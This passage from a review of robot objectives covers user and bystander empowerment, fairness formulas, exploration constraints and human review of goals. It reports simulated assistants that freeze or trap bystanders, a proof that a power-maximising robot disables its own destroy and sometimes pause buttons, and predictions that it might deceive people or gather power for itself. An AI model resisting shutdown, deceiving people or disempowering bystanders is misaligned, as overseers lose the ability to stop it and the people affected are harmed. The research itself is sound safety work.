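| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

By this definition, any drop counts. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to hinder it would score about 50%, so several of these figures do not show systematic harm on their own, though the 96% clearly does. That assistant repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

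In one of the layouts with the most disempowerment, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. Neither assistant had an objective that opposed the bystander. They resemble the homeostatic agents that let a partner starve unless the partner's hunger was part of their own drive.

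The obvious fix is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. With the combined objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Someone therefore has to decide how much the user should give up for the bystander, and weighting the two equally is only one option.

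### Sharing control among many people

A plain sum can also favour people who already have a lot of control. Suppose a user has 3 bits of power and a bystander has 1. If the assistant could raise the user to 5 bits by taking the bystander's only bit, the sum would rise from 4 to 5.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that discourages such trades. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, then derived a closely related one from a list of axioms. Both start from the goals that a person might have, without guessing which one the person has now. With the parameter values they recommend, one person's power is

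I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it. The 2026 version also discounts goals that take longer to reach. Two goals that the person can certainly achieve give 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, because the formula favours reliable choices.

The 2026 paper combines the power of everyone affected as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

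The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, taking the bystander's last bit in the example lowers P from 0.68 to −0.04, so the robot would refuse.

This protection has limits. If three people have 1 bit each, and one loses everything while the other two rise to 3 bits, P goes up from −0.58 to −0.32, so the robot would accept the trade. With ξ = 2 it would refuse, but a large enough number of people who gained could still outweigh one who lost. The axioms narrow down the shape of the formula, but the designer still has to choose ξ.

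The evidence that an agent can learn from such an objective comes from one experiment in the 2025 paper. A simulated robot shared a small grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, even though it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but the grid had only one person, so the experiment could not test how the objective shares power among several people.

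The 2026 paper has proofs about small imaginary situations and no experiments. One proof concerns how many options a robot should offer to somebody who makes mistakes. If the person picks the right option with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1) when there are k options, the best number is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses, and ζ is the exponent (2 above) in the formula for individual power. With β = 2, the robot would offer about six options, whereas a robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible.

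Another, less reassuring proof concerns a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if it expects people to press the buttons too often or considers its help too valuable. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness could therefore prevent people from stopping it when they had good reason to.

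Heitzig and Potham also make predictions they have not proved. They expect the robot to follow social norms and usually to divide resources equally. They also think it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate, or gain more power for itself than it gave to anyone else. They leave open whether such effects would be undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so raised its measure of human power. This reasoning holds only if the measure is right, and they warn that it probably misses some aspects of power. For that reason, their robot only "softly" maximises the measure and sometimes takes actions with lower scores.

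### Limits on exploration

A designer can also keep the intrinsic goal unchanged and restrict how the robot pursues it. The simplest restriction is a penalty, such as losing 10 points for entering a forbidden room. But if the robot expects 12 points of curiosity reward inside, it will still go in. In an unfamiliar house, nobody knows in advance how much curiosity reward is behind a door, so no fixed penalty is sure to be large enough.

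A constraint keeps the harm separate from the reward:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

Here cₜ is the harm done at step t, and the budget b is the most harm the designer will tolerate. The budget stays the same however interesting the room is. But the limit applies to an average, so a robot with a budget above 0 might still enter the room occasionally. A budget of 0 rules this out, provided that the robot can recognise the room and learn the rule without breaking it first.

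Baldassarre and colleagues propose something similar, in which the robot must fully satisfy safety needs before it pursues any mission, but they have not tested this. Under this rule, a robot that can never be certain it will not break a cup might never start cleaning. Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention the option of maximising some other quantity while keeping human power at or above its starting level, but warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

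Removing a dangerous action is easier to enforce, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it can help a lot. When the assistant inferred the user's goal, the rate of disempowerment was 96% if it could freeze the bystander and 58% if it could not. But restricting the assistant's abilities sometimes made it less safe. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, those that had to stand next to a box to move it disempowered the bystander in 56% of layouts, compared with 31% for those that could move any box. The more restricted assistants had bodies that could block the way, and they had fewer ways to help the user without obstructing someone else.

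A simulator keeps early mistakes harmless and lets designers measure side effects before the robot meets anyone, as Yang and colleagues did with the bystander's empowerment. However, designers can only measure effects on what the simulator includes. The assistant that froze people would have looked helpful on a grid with no bystander, and a simulated house without personal bags would not show whether a robot searches them.

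People can review a robot's proposed goals before it acts on them. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested this by writing 45 vague instructions, such as "place the apples where they belong". A language model turned each one into a detailed description, sometimes with questions to the user, a picture of the intended result, or both. The researchers scored how close each description was in meaning to an ideal one, with 1 meaning identical. The original instructions scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Pictures alone clearly improved scores on some tasks, but only conversations led to consistently high scores. Conversations took an average of three rounds with a picture and 4.5 without one.

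Those users had approved the descriptions that later led to the six invalid attempts at stacking. A description can sound right but omit something the formula needs. The similarity score has a related weakness, since two sentences can be very similar overall but differ in one decisive word, such as "left" or "right". Showing the user what the robot plans to do, perhaps in a simulated video, alongside the description would help.

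A robot does not always do better by asking for confirmation more often. In one of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 examples, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay lowers the value of success by 1%. The robot can ask the person to confirm, and it starts again if the answers disagree.

| Confirmations | Chance of finally doing the wrong thing | Discounted chance of success |
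|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.958 |

By this measure, the robot should ask once. A designer might reasonably prefer two confirmations if the wrong action could injure somebody, but the formula treats every failure to reach the goal alike.

Review also takes human time. A person could approve each of the 50 rounds of play in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a robot that writes programs, but could not approve several motor commands a second. A person who approves a goal such as "lift the tissue box" also learns little about what the arm might knock over on the way.

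### What people still have to specify

All these approaches still require someone to write an objective, but they differ in which part people write and how easily people could notice a mistake.

| Approach | What people still specify | What can happen if they leave something out |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The user's wishes, the built-in needs and the things to avoid | The robot sorts the fruit correctly and searches a bag to find more |
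| Searching for a reward | The fitness measure, the candidate rewards and the environments | The search selects a harmful reward because it raises fitness |
| Human empowerment | Whose control counts, how to share it, and how people behave | Somebody outside the formula loses control |
| Limits on exploration | The harms, the budgets and the forbidden actions | The robot explores freely in ways that no rule covers |

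A written purpose depends heavily on the user, who may have to state a new one for every kind of task. But the user can also read and correct it. An error in the fitness measure is harder to find because the search turns the measure into numbers such as −0.05 and −0.01, whose effects appear only after a lifetime of learning.

Human empowerment needs the least information about particular tasks, since the robot in the locked-door experiment could help without knowing where the person was going. But a single formula governs everything the robot does, so a wrong value of ξ or leaving a person out of the formula affects every task. Limits require the designer to know only what people would not accept, which is usually easier to list than everything they want. However, limits give the robot no reason to learn anything useful, so they have to be combined with one of the other approaches.

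Researchers have mostly tested these approaches separately. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested a robot with a user who could correct it, but no bystander was involved. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' tests of assistants could not object. A natural next test would give a curious robot a user's purpose in a setting with a bystander and a room it must not enter, then measure how often it enters the room and how much control the bystander loses.
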